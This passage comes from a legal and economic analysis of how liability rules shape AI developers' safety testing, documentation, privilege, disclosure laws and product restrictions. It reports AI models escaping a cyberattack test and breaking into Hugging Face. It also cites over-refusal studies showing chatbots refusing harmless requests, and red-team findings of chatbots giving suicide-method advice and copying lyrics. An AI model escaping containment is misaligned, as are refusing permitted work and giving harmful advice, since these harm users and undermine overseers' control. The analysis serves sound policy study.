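A developer can use test data to defend its chatbot's design, but the same data can show that the developer knew about a danger before someone got hurt. A developer that fears this may test less or write less down.

### How a test report becomes evidence

Suppose a developer's red team (employees who attack the company's product to find its faults) tests a chatbot before release. The team poses as a distressed teenager in 200 long conversations, and the chatbot gives advice about suicide methods in six. The team also asks for the lyrics of 50 famous songs and receives 20 nearly word for word. Its report recommends delaying the release by six weeks to add a cutoff and a lyrics filter. A vice president replies by email that the company can't miss its launch date, and the company releases the chatbot unchanged. Within a year,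 a bereaved family and a music publisher have sued.

Unless a legal privilege applies, the developer has to give both plaintiffs the report and the email in discovery. The family has to show that a careful company would have foreseen the danger. They can use the report to show what the developer knew, instead of relying on experts to argue about what it should have known. Proof of what it knew also helps them show that it failed to warn users.

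The publisher doesn't need the report to prove infringement, but could use it to argue that the infringement was willful. A finding of willfulness would raise the maximum statutory damages for 20 songs from $600,000 to $3 million.

The family may also seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. In California, the family needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. The email is more damaging than the report on this point, since a company that finds a fault and fixes it has not disregarded anyone's safety. The sender's rank also matters, because a California company generally owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in it or approved it. This gives senior managers a reason not to ask for the red team's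 report.

### When not testing is cheaper

The table compares the developer's options in a hypothetical case. The test costs $1 million, and the repair costs $8 million and reduces serious injuries from 20 to 5.

| Developer's choice | Injuries | Chance that each leads to payment (q) | Payment (D) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | 20 | 30% | $5 million | $30 million |
| Tests and repairs | 5 | 30% | $5 million | $16.5 million |
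| Tests and releases the product unchanged | 20 | 60% | $10 million | $121 million |
| Doesn't test, and courts treat that as careless | 20 | 60% | $5 million | $60 million |

Testing is the cheapest choice if the developer repairs the problems it finds, but the developer may not know before testing whether a repair will be possible. If it would release the product even without a repair, testing saves money only if the chance of a successful repair is above 87 percent. That threshold falls to 58 percent if courts treat failure to test as careless. The developer could also cancel the release, but that may cost more than any of these lawsuits.

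### How plaintiffs have used companies' records

In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles ruled against Meta after seeing records of this kind. The New Mexico jury saw internal documents and employee warnings that Meta had disregarded, according to Stanford Law School. The state argued that the evidence showed Meta had deliberately designed its platforms to addict young users. The Los Angeles jury saw similar evidence, and half of the damages it awarded were punitive. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* reports that on June 9 the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Jurors don't publish their reasons, so nobody can say how much the documents added to the award.

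In a separate federal case, school districts allege that Meta ran a study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious, and then ended the research. Meta says the study's method was flawed. The plaintiffs now cite both the result and the decision to stop, so ending the research did not keep it out of court.

OpenAI's records became an issue after an accident during testing. In July 2026, the company was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when the models escaped the test system and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) that an internal team had seen warning signs in late May, though their significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related problem in early July.

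Seven weeks later, eight states sued. Their complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about the incident, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Four of the attorneys general also pointed to those admissions when announcing their suits, according to Carolino's *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (2026). The states say the dangers were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Florida had already alleged in June that OpenAI ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company, according to the state's Attorney General.

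The suits are only modest evidence that OpenAI's candor hurt it legally, because OpenAI could not have kept the incident secret. Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion itself and reported it to the FBI, according to a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues sent OpenAI on August 3. The officials had already concluded from press reports that the company was "on notice of the risks." The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena two days before OpenAI published its account. Most of the states' claims concern children and consumers, so the states might well have sued without the incident. However, OpenAI's admission about late May could help a plaintiff prove knowledge.

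Iowa's extra count concerns the testing of autonomous agents, so a developer could reduce its exposure to similar claims by testing more carefully. But in the August letter, the 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop prompting its models to attempt advanced cyberattacks in internal tests until it could show that it would run such tests responsibly. OpenAI uses these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. If it stopped testing altogether, it would avoid another such accident but know less about the products it sells.

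### The ChatGPT logs

Developers create chat logs automatically, and in the New York Times case these logs have caused trouble for OpenAI both when it kept them and when it deleted them. In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting logs that might show copying. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the logs that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would. Wang's *Order* (2025) of May 13 required it to keep all the logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it.

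That duty ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved two weeks later, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI had to keep most of the logs it had already set aside, but not those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. Maatman and his co-authors, all lawyers, advise other companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users or regions, so that a court has a narrower option than ordering them to keep everything.

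The publishers had meanwhile asked for a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted while reserving the right to seek more. OpenAI then proposed to search the logs itself and hand over only conversations involving the publishers' work. Wang rejected the proposal, and Judge Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Stein thought the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and an existing confidentiality order gave users enough protection.

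OpenAI resisted handing over the full sample but now relies on it, because its expert found only 24 verbatim copies in it. The 88 million logs that Wang ordered it to produce in March may help it less because, as Bloomberg Law reports, they date from before OpenAI introduced its filter against copied text. Comparing the two sets might show that the filter works well, but it might also show how much ChatGPT copied without it.

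The publishers want to stop OpenAI from using the 20 million logs. In a motion for sanctions filed on July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI told the court it could not efficiently search its training data or its logs for their articles, when it had already done so. They say this came out only when a company witness testified a second time, in April 2026. They also allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, and that some deletions continued after Wang's order. They want the judge to instruct the jury that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying, or would have if OpenAI had produced them properly.

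If the court agrees, OpenAI could lose the benefit of the low copying rate that its expert found. For some of these penalties, the publishers must prove intent. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. If the company was merely careless, the judge may order only what is necessary to cure the harm.

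These penalties apply to records that a company should have preserved once it expected a lawsuit, but generally not to tests it never ran. A developer with no interest in safety would therefore do better not to create a record than to destroy one.

### Why ignorance is a weak defense

In negligence and failure-to-warn cases, courts often expect a manufacturer to know what an expert in its field would know, including what reasonable tests would reveal. Much of the evidence that models invent facts is already public, and Stanford Law School points out that OpenAI itself has published research on why they do. A developer could therefore hardly argue that it had no way of knowing about the problem, even if it had never tested for it.

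A developer's employees may also know more than its files show. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the state complaints rely on whistleblowers and internal watchdogs to argue that OpenAI should have known about the dangers. The August letter demanded that OpenAI preserve records of employees' requests for more safeguards and protect employees who report unlawful or harmful activities. If a developer tells employees not to write down safety concerns, one of them may tell a jury about that instruction.

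Good records can also help a developer win a case. OpenAI's evidence of its work to reduce errors helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation suit in Georgia. A developer that has to justify its chatbot's design under California's risk-benefit test will find it very hard to do so without data on false alarms. Test records can defeat a claim for punitive damages if they show that managers took a warning seriously, even if their fix failed.

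Courts might even make testing a condition of building new models. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the state suits seek to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless the developer can demonstrate that it is aligned with human values. No court has granted such an order, but a developer under one could not continue that work without test results.

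Courts could also rely less on internal documents. Mukherjee and Chang propose treating an AI system's safety architecture (its built-in safeguards) as evidence of how much care its developer took. A missing safeguard would then count against a developer even if no internal document mentioned it. But a court would still need tests to tell whether a safeguard works in practice.

Avoiding tests is therefore a poor strategy for a well-known danger such as encouraging suicide. It may work better for a danger that nobody outside the company has thought of, because a plaintiff would struggle to show that a careful developer would have looked for it. Society also stands to learn the most from tests for such unknown dangers.

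### Do later repairs count as an admission?

A developer may worry that adding a safeguard after an injury will look like an admission that the old product was unsafe. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars plaintiffs from using the safeguard to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning.

In August 2026, for example, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations, according to Fortune. A family suing in federal court over a teenager's death in 2025 could not use the new version to prove that the old one was defective. But if OpenAI claimed that stronger protections had been impossible in 2025, the family could use the new version to show that they were feasible.

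The rule also covers only repairs made after the plaintiff's injury, so it doesn't help a developer sued by someone hurt after the repair. Many courts exclude only the repair and admit the investigation that led to it. A developer might keep a new cutoff out of evidence but not the study that explained why the old chatbot needed one.

States have their own versions of the rule against using later repairs to prove fault. The California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version does not apply to strict liability claims over defective products, so the plaintiffs in the coordinated San Francisco cases might be able to cite later safeguards for those claims. The court reasoned that a mass producer would not risk many more lawsuits by leaving a product dangerous just to keep one plaintiff from mentioning an improvement. That reasoning seems right for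 a developer with millions of users, provided that the repair is cheap compared with the lawsuits it prevents.

### Can lawyers keep safety work confidential?

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what employees tell the company's lawyers but does not cover the underlying facts. In the invented example, the developer could withhold its lawyer's memo assessing the risk of a lawsuit, but sending the lawyer a copy of the six dangerous conversations would not let it withhold them.

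A related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects litigation. After a data breach at Capital One, the bank's law firm commissioned a report on what had gone wrong. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report because the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway. Most tests that a developer runs before releasing a model are open to the same objection, since engineers need the results whether or not anyone sues.

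The News Plaintiffs asked for the analyses of copied text that OpenAI had done since their suits began, or at least a list of those it was withholding as privileged. The court refused but left them free to ask again.

Even where privilege applies, it makes testing less useful. Lawyers have to limit who sees a confidential analysis, so the engineers who could repair the fault may learn less about it. A developer also usually cannot show jurors the favorable parts of a privileged study while withholding the rest, so if it relies on its testing at trial, the plaintiff will see the failures too.

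### Laws that require disclosure

State laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, now require some of these records. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to summarize their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

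New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which no other state had required when the governor signed the bill in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

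A developer covered by these laws can no longer avoid creating a required record by choosing not to look for risks, but it can control the wording. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a precise promise is riskier than a vague one. The state can much more easily prove that a developer broke a promise to delay any model that fails a named test than a promise to "take appropriate steps." Illinois's audits may reduce the incentive to be vague if auditors insist on commitments they can check, though each audit report will be another document for plaintiffs to request.

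California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a newspaper cannot get them from the state. The exemption does not stop an injured person from requesting the developer's own copy in discovery.

The laws also don't cover the harms at issue in most of the current lawsuits. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, through means such as a biological weapon or an AI-run cyberattack. A developer doesn't have to publish how often its chatbot recites song lyrics, falsely accuses people of crimes or mishandles a conversation with a suicidal teenager, and it can still choose whether to test for these problems.

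### Could the law protect safety reports without protecting carelessness?

Aviation offers one model. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally cannot use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report involves an accident or a crime. A separate federal law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages suits, although the parties can still use its investigators' factual findings.

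A similar law for AI could keep a developer's incident report out of court while leaving the underlying logs available to victims. Developers would then have less reason to write vague reports. Only a few companies build frontier models, so anonymity would be harder to provide than it is for NASA, which can hide one pilot among thousands. Anyone who read about an agent that escaped a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face would know which company was responsible.

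A privilege for self-audits would let developers withhold their own safety reviews. Federal courts have mostly been reluctant to create one. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews, partly because companies already have good reasons to prevent accidents and the lawsuits that follow.

In the earlier example, a full privilege would reduce the cost of testing the product and then releasing it unchanged from $121 million to $31 million. Testing would then save money if the chance of a successful repair were above about 7 percent, rather than 87 percent. But the developer would have less reason to act on the result. If the repair cost $25 million instead of $8 million, testing and repairing would cost $33.5 million. A developer without the privilege would still make the repair, to avoid the $121 million cost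 of releasing the product unchanged, while one with the privilege would save $2.5 million by leaving the danger in place.

Some states grant a privilege for environmental audits only if the company promptly corrects the violations it finds. A privilege for AI tests with the same condition would keep developers under pressure to fix the problems they find. But it would do little to encourage testing by developers that doubt they can fix what a test reveals, and those developers are the most tempted not to test.

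Protecting outside researchers avoids this problem because the developer does not decide whether they test its systems. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing systems in good faith. Some useful tests, such as those in which researchers defeated chatbots' safeguards to extract books, risk breaking a company's terms of use. A law could turn the promise into a right, provided that researchers protect users' data and give the developer time to fix a fault before publishing their findings.

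Once outsiders publicly report a danger, the developer can no longer plausibly say that it did not know. In October 2026, the watchdog group Common Sense Media announced that some protections in ChatGPT's teenage version do not work as intended, according to Fortune. If one of those protections fails again and a teenager is injured, the teenager's lawyers can cite that warning even if OpenAI never ran a similar test. But outside researchers can test only the systems they can access, and OpenAI used the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion only internally.

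## Have lawsuits changed what developers do?

Several AI companies have restricted their products since people began suing them. Some of the restrictions resemble what the plaintiffs wanted, but regulators, journalists and legislators were often demanding the same things in the same months. The evidence from medicine is firmer, because researchers have compared doctors and manufacturers at high risk of lawsuits with similar ones at little or no risk.

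| Company | Lawsuit | Product change | Other pressures at the time | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Garcia, October 2024 | No open-ended chat for under-18s, announced October 29, 2025 | Federal inquiry, Senate bill, new California law, news reports | News reports and questions from regulators |
| OpenAI | Raine, August 26, 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025; age prediction, January 2026 | Federal inquiry, Senate hearing, plans to allow adult content | Work already under way on teen safety |
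| xAI | St. Clair, January 2026 | Limits on editing photos of real people, January 14, 2026 | Bans in two countries, investigations in several others | Preventing abuse and obeying local law |
| Udio | Record companies, June 2024 | No downloads of users' songs, October 2025 | Demand for a licensed service | Its settlement with Universal |

### Character.AI

Character.AI tightened its rules for minors at least twice. On the day Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, the company introduced changes meant to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25, 2025. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day at first and less in later weeks, according to Nolan's (2025) *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting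 lawsuits*. SiliconANGLE (2025) expected about 10 percent of the app's 20 million users to leave because of the ban.

The company attributed its decision to news reports, regulators' questions, and feedback from parents and safety experts. Futurism noted that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research. The omission of the lawsuits proves little about whether they influenced the decision, since few defendants would volunteer that a lawsuit had led them to fix their product.

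Character.AI also faced pressure outside the courts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was questioning it and six other companies about chatbots' effects on children. California's governor had signed a law on companion chatbots two weeks before the announcement, and senators introduced a bill to ban them for minors the week of the announcement. Reporters had also found a character modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a user who said she was a child.

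Two of the families' lawyers disagreed about how much the ban would achieve. Matthew Bergman said he had not seen a company take responsibility this way in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Meetali Jain said the ban "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently," because the same designs can manipulate adults. Kathleen Farley of the trade group Chamber of Progress compared the ban to film ratings. She thought more companies might check ages in response to government investigations and to public anger that the lawsuits had generated. If she is right, the suits may have worked mainly by drawing the attention of reporters and officials, and their effect would be larger than the damages alone would predict.

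### OpenAI

On August 26, 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI promised parental controls. The company wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to publish its plans sooner than intended, and acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

A week later, OpenAI said parents would be able to link their account to their child's, switch off ChatGPT's memory and receive an alert if the child seemed to be in acute distress. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) dates the start of this work to earlier in the year. The Independent read this as an indirect suggestion that the controls were not a response to Raine's death. Both accounts could be partly true, since a lawsuit can speed up a project already under way.

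OpenAI described its age prediction plan on September 16, the day Raine's father and Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee and five days after the FTC announced its inquiry. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) mentions talks with advocacy groups and policymakers. The system, which OpenAI began introducing in January 2026, estimates a user's age from signals such as the times of day they are active. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the restrictions for minors, which adults can remove by taking a selfie for an identity-checking service, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

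OpenAI also had a commercial reason to sort users by age. Profit's *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the company was preparing to allow adult content. It needed to keep children away from that content even without the lawsuits. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published that August, presents the teenage version largely as a study aid, with homework reminders and quizzes alongside the stronger protections.

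Age checks and parental controls were among the measures the Raines had asked the court to order, although predicting a user's age is a weaker check than verifying it. The overlap suggests that the lawsuit may have influenced the changes, but senators and child safety groups were asking for similar things. When the version for teenagers appeared, Torney and Radesky welcomed the idea in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* but asked for evidence that its protections worked.

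### Grok's image tools

xAI restricted its Grok chatbot before the best-known deepfake suit began. On January 14, 2026, the company said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, then sued over sexual images of herself. Her law firm dates the suit to January 15 in C.A. Goldberg's *Filed* (2026). CP24's *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images* (2026) gives the previous day, but also places the suit after xAI's announcement.

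Governments had moved faster than plaintiffs. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, Britain and the European Union were investigating, and California opened an investigation on the day of the announcement. The scale of the problem helps explain why governments acted quickly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, in a study cited in a later complaint, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

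The January restrictions had gaps. The Associated Press found the next morning that free users could still edit images through a button on X and through Grok's own website and app. On March 9, the Dutch nonprofit Offlimits showed an Amsterdam court that Grok could still undress people in photos. On March 26, the court ordered xAI to stop generating such images without the person's permission (Cyprus Mail, *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images*, 2026). The judge accepted that X had done some work on the problem but thought it unclear whether the changes worked (The Record, *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines*).

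The Dutch order is more likely than a pending damages claim to produce a specific change, because the companies owe €100,000 for each day of delay. The penalty is capped at €10 million, so it stops growing after 100 days. The companies also had to tell Offlimits in writing how they had complied, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

Oregon and Virginia sued the companies behind Grok on November 23, 2026. Oregon alleges that the January measures did not fully solve the problem and that Grok lacked several standard industry safeguards, including adequate testing before release. The company says it "acted promptly to tighten its protections" and that its software now screens every request and every image, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). Virginia alleges that people produced abusive images even after X limited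 some features to paying subscribers, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). No court has ruled on either state's allegations.

### Licensing deals

AI companies have bought many licenses since the copyright suits began, but OpenAI made agreements with the Associated Press in July 2023 and the German publisher Axel Springer that December, both before The New York Times sued. A license can also give a chatbot current articles to quote, which old training data does not contain. The deals are therefore weak evidence that developers were buying protection from lawsuits.

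The music generator Udio is a clearer case. Universal and other record companies sued it in June 2024. When Udio settled with Universal in October 2025, it agreed to build a licensed service and stopped letting users download the songs they made. The lawsuit led directly to these changes, just as a separate lawsuit led Anthropic to agree to destroy its pirated book files. But ending downloads only limits where the songs can go, and does not show that Udio's model copies less.

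### Why these examples are not enough

Nobody knows what these companies would have done without the lawsuits, and no similar developer faced the same pressure from the press and regulators without the legal risk. Meta is the closest comparison. It announced parental controls for its AI characters in 2025 after Reuters reported that its internal guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, though Meta disputed the examples. Meta was not a defendant in the Character.AI or OpenAI cases, so bad publicity may be enough to produce such a change. But Meta could see its competitors being sued, and a suit against one developer raises expected liability for all of them, so a company that hasn't been sued yet is a poor control group.

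The sample is also biased. Plaintiffs mostly sue developers with many users and alarming news coverage, the ones most likely to change even without a lawsuit. Companies announce new safeguards but rarely announce canceled ones. The four examples show that developers can add restrictions within weeks, but not what share of the restrictions lawsuits caused, how large the effect was or whether it made users safer.

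Differences in one company's policies across jurisdictions can be more informative. xAI said it would block certain images only where they are illegal. Musk's reputation and the company's engineers were the same everywhere, so the difference must come from the law, or at least from how the company understood it. But this is evidence about the effect of prohibitions and regulators, and only weak evidence about the effect of suits for damages.

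### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used the US military's rules on who can sue to estimate how the threat of a lawsuit affects care. Active-duty members cannot sue over treatment at a military hospital, but their relatives can. Both groups can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average stay at civilian hospitals costs $9,500 for service members and $10,000 for their relatives. Both groups can sue, so the $500 gap probably reflects the service members' better health. If the costs at military hospitals are $9,000 and $10,000, the gap there is $1,000, and immunity is the likely reason for the extra $500. Patients might choose hospitals for reasons related to their health, so the researchers also looked at what happened when base hospitals closed and people had to get care elsewhere.

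Immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the reduction came from fewer diagnostic tests, according to an interview about the study, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence "suggestive." If they are right, the threat of lawsuits led doctors to order tests that cost money without noticeably helping patients.

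MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?* reports that the same researchers found the opposite result for childbirth. In a separate study of military hospitals, doctors with immunity performed about 4 percent more cesarean sections. Gruber attributes this to doctors doing less when they fear being sued over something they did. Liability can therefore increase or reduce treatment, depending on whether doctors are more likely to be sued for doing too little or too much.

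Chatbot developers usually face more legal risk from a harmful answer than from an unnecessary refusal. People have sued over answers that allegedly encouraged a suicide or falsely accused someone of a crime, while a user who gets no answer to a harmless question can rarely show a loss. A user in crisis who is left without help may be an exception. The medical results suggest that liability would push developers toward refusing, but they don't show whether the extra refusals would prevent many injuries.

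### Medical devices and the companies that supply them

Liability can also remove useful products from the market. DuPont supplied a polymer to Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants. When the implants failed and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, many patients sued DuPont. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Implants were a small part of these companies' business, and several large suppliers stopped selling materials to implant makers.

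*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It left out jaw and breast implants, which had caused the lawsuits, so it measured the effect on other implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign implant makers, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. The suppliers' own patenting did not change noticeably. Congress exempted most material suppliers from liability in 1998, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

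A company that sells access to a general AI model is in a position like DuPont's. It may earn very little from a startup that builds a mental health app, yet be the only defendant with enough money to pay if the app harms someone. It could monitor the startup or refuse to sell to it. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen, because many of the businesses building on a large supplier's product are small.

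*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), a later study of the device makers themselves, is more encouraging. It followed 45 large companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the product category under litigation. Companies in that category that had not been sued slowed down about half as much. New products returned to their earlier rate about two years after the litigation ended, and the researchers found no drop in other categories or in patenting.

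The devices that companies introduced during and after litigation also appeared to be safer, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the slowdown. The researchers could not calculate injury rates because nobody knew how many patients used each device. They looked instead at how many of the reported problems were injuries or deaths, and at whether companies' patents concerned safety.

Some companies may have delayed safer designs until the lawsuits ended, for fear that plaintiffs would use a redesign as evidence against the original. Character.AI and OpenAI did not wait, perhaps because changing software is quick and each month of delay exposes millions of people to the old version.

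The same study found that public reports of device problems made lawsuits more likely. The 5.8 million reports that a government program kept out of the public database between 1999 and 2019 did not have this effect. This gives AI developers some reason to worry that publishing their incident reports could lead to lawsuits.

### When withdrawal is cheaper than care

A developer concerned only with cost will keep a product if its profit before safety spending and liability, V, exceeds the lowest total it can achieve for those two costs:

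**V > C + p·q·D**

Suppose a companion chatbot for teenagers earns $20 million a year, and the cheapest combination of safety work and expected liability costs $30 million. The developer will withdraw it, because it collects only a small part of the chatbot's value to users. If users value the chatbot at $200 million and it causes $25 million of harm, society loses from the withdrawal. If the harm is $300 million, withdrawal is the right result. Character.AI's decision looks like a withdrawal from one group of users, but nobody has measured what those users lost or gained.

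Under the same formula, DuPont could easily abandon implants because V was tiny for the company, even though it was not tiny for patients who needed a heart valve.

### Takedowns and FOSTA

Websites may remove lawful material when removing it is cheaper than checking whether it infringes. To keep its safe harbor from copyright damages, a host must remove material promptly after a proper complaint. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, examined a random sample of about 1,800 complaints from more than 108 million, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4 percent targeted material that did not match the work the sender claimed to own. Another 28 percent were clearly questionable, for instance because the material might be fair use.

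These are error rates for complaints, some of which Google rejected. But several services told the researchers that they removed material when in doubt, because wrongly keeping it could lead to statutory damages. People seldom sue when a host removes their lawful videos, so the host saves money by erring toward removal.

In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which removed part of Section 230's protection from services that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking. Within days of the final vote, before the president had signed the bill, Craigslist closed its entire US personals section, including ordinary dating ads. It said it could not keep the section open without putting its other services at risk. This is unusually direct evidence that the threat of liability can change what a company does, because Craigslist named the law as its reason and acted before anyone had sued under it.

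The threat of liability was enough to change what websites did, even with few cases. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, found that prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal offense only once and that no court had awarded damages under its civil provision. It also found that the online sex market had scattered to other sites, some of them overseas, where police had more trouble gathering evidence. Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 people who sold sex online for a 2020 study, and 72 percent said their finances had become less stable. Their survey had no comparison group. The government had also seized Backpage, the largest advertising site, five days before FOSTA became law, so neither study can cleanly separate the effects of the law from those of the seizure.

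### Do chatbots refuse too much because of legal risk?

When a chatbot declines a harmless request, researchers call it over-refusal. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, a test of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of them outright. When the researchers removed the few sentences of standard instructions that Meta had chosen to supply with the model, the figure dropped to 14 percent, which means those instructions caused much of the over-refusal. In OR-Bench, a larger test from 2024, models that refused dangerous requests more often generally refused harmless ones more often too.

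Those models are now old, and newer filters can be much more precise. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that an improved set of classifiers, designed to stop people from getting help with weapons, refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. At that rate, a billion ordinary requests would produce 500,000 refusals, though some may be correct. The figure covers only refusals by these classifiers, while XSTest measures refusals by the model itself, so comparing the two results does not show how much over-refusal has declined.

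No published study appears to have linked a chatbot's refusal rate to legal risk. Developers have other reasons to refuse requests: to avoid bad publicity, to satisfy business customers and to prevent harms they care about. The weapons classifiers, for example, address a danger that has not been central to the lawsuits. A convincing study would need to show that, after a ruling, refusals rose on the topics the ruling covered but not on other topics.

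Customers, by contrast, push for fewer restrictions. *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage* (Belanger, 2025) reports that when OpenAI introduced the controls, some users demanded that the company treat them like adults. An expanded class action over sexual images of children alleges that Stability AI weakened the safeguards on its image generator after users complained, according to *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai's Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (SC Media, 2026). If the allegation is true, the users who complained had more influence at the time than the people the safeguards might have protected, most of whom were not customers.

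## Which liability rules would reward safety work, and which would penalize it?

A liability rule that makes developers pay more does not always make them test more. Suppose an AI system has a 10 percent chance of causing $100 million of harm, and an audit and a fix would together cost $3 million and lower the chance to 4 percent. Expected harm would fall from $10 million to $4 million, so society would gain $3 million after paying for the work. The table shows whether the developer would also gain under five possible rules.

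| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the work | Expected cost with the work | Developer's gain from the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | $0 | $3M + $0 = $3M | −$3M |
| Strict liability | 10% × $100M = $10M | $3M + (4% × $100M) = $7M | $3M |
| Negligence, if courts accept the work as reasonable care | 10% × $100M = $10M | $3M + $0 = $3M | $7M |
| Safe harbor that requires the audit and fix | 10% × $100M = $10M | $3M + $0 = $3M | $7M |
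| Liability only for dangers the developer knew about | 10% × 1/5 × $100M = $2M | $3M + (4% × $100M) = $7M | −$5M |

The last row assumes that victims can prove what the developer knew in every case if it ran an audit, but in only one case out of five if it didn't. This rule discourages safety work even more than immunity does, because the audit supplies the evidence that makes the developer pay.

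Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that economists derive results like these by assuming that companies are rational and fully informed and that courts work properly. Real courts make mistakes and cannot see everything a developer does, and these problems weaken some of the rules more than others.

### Why hiding the audit would not fix a knowledge rule

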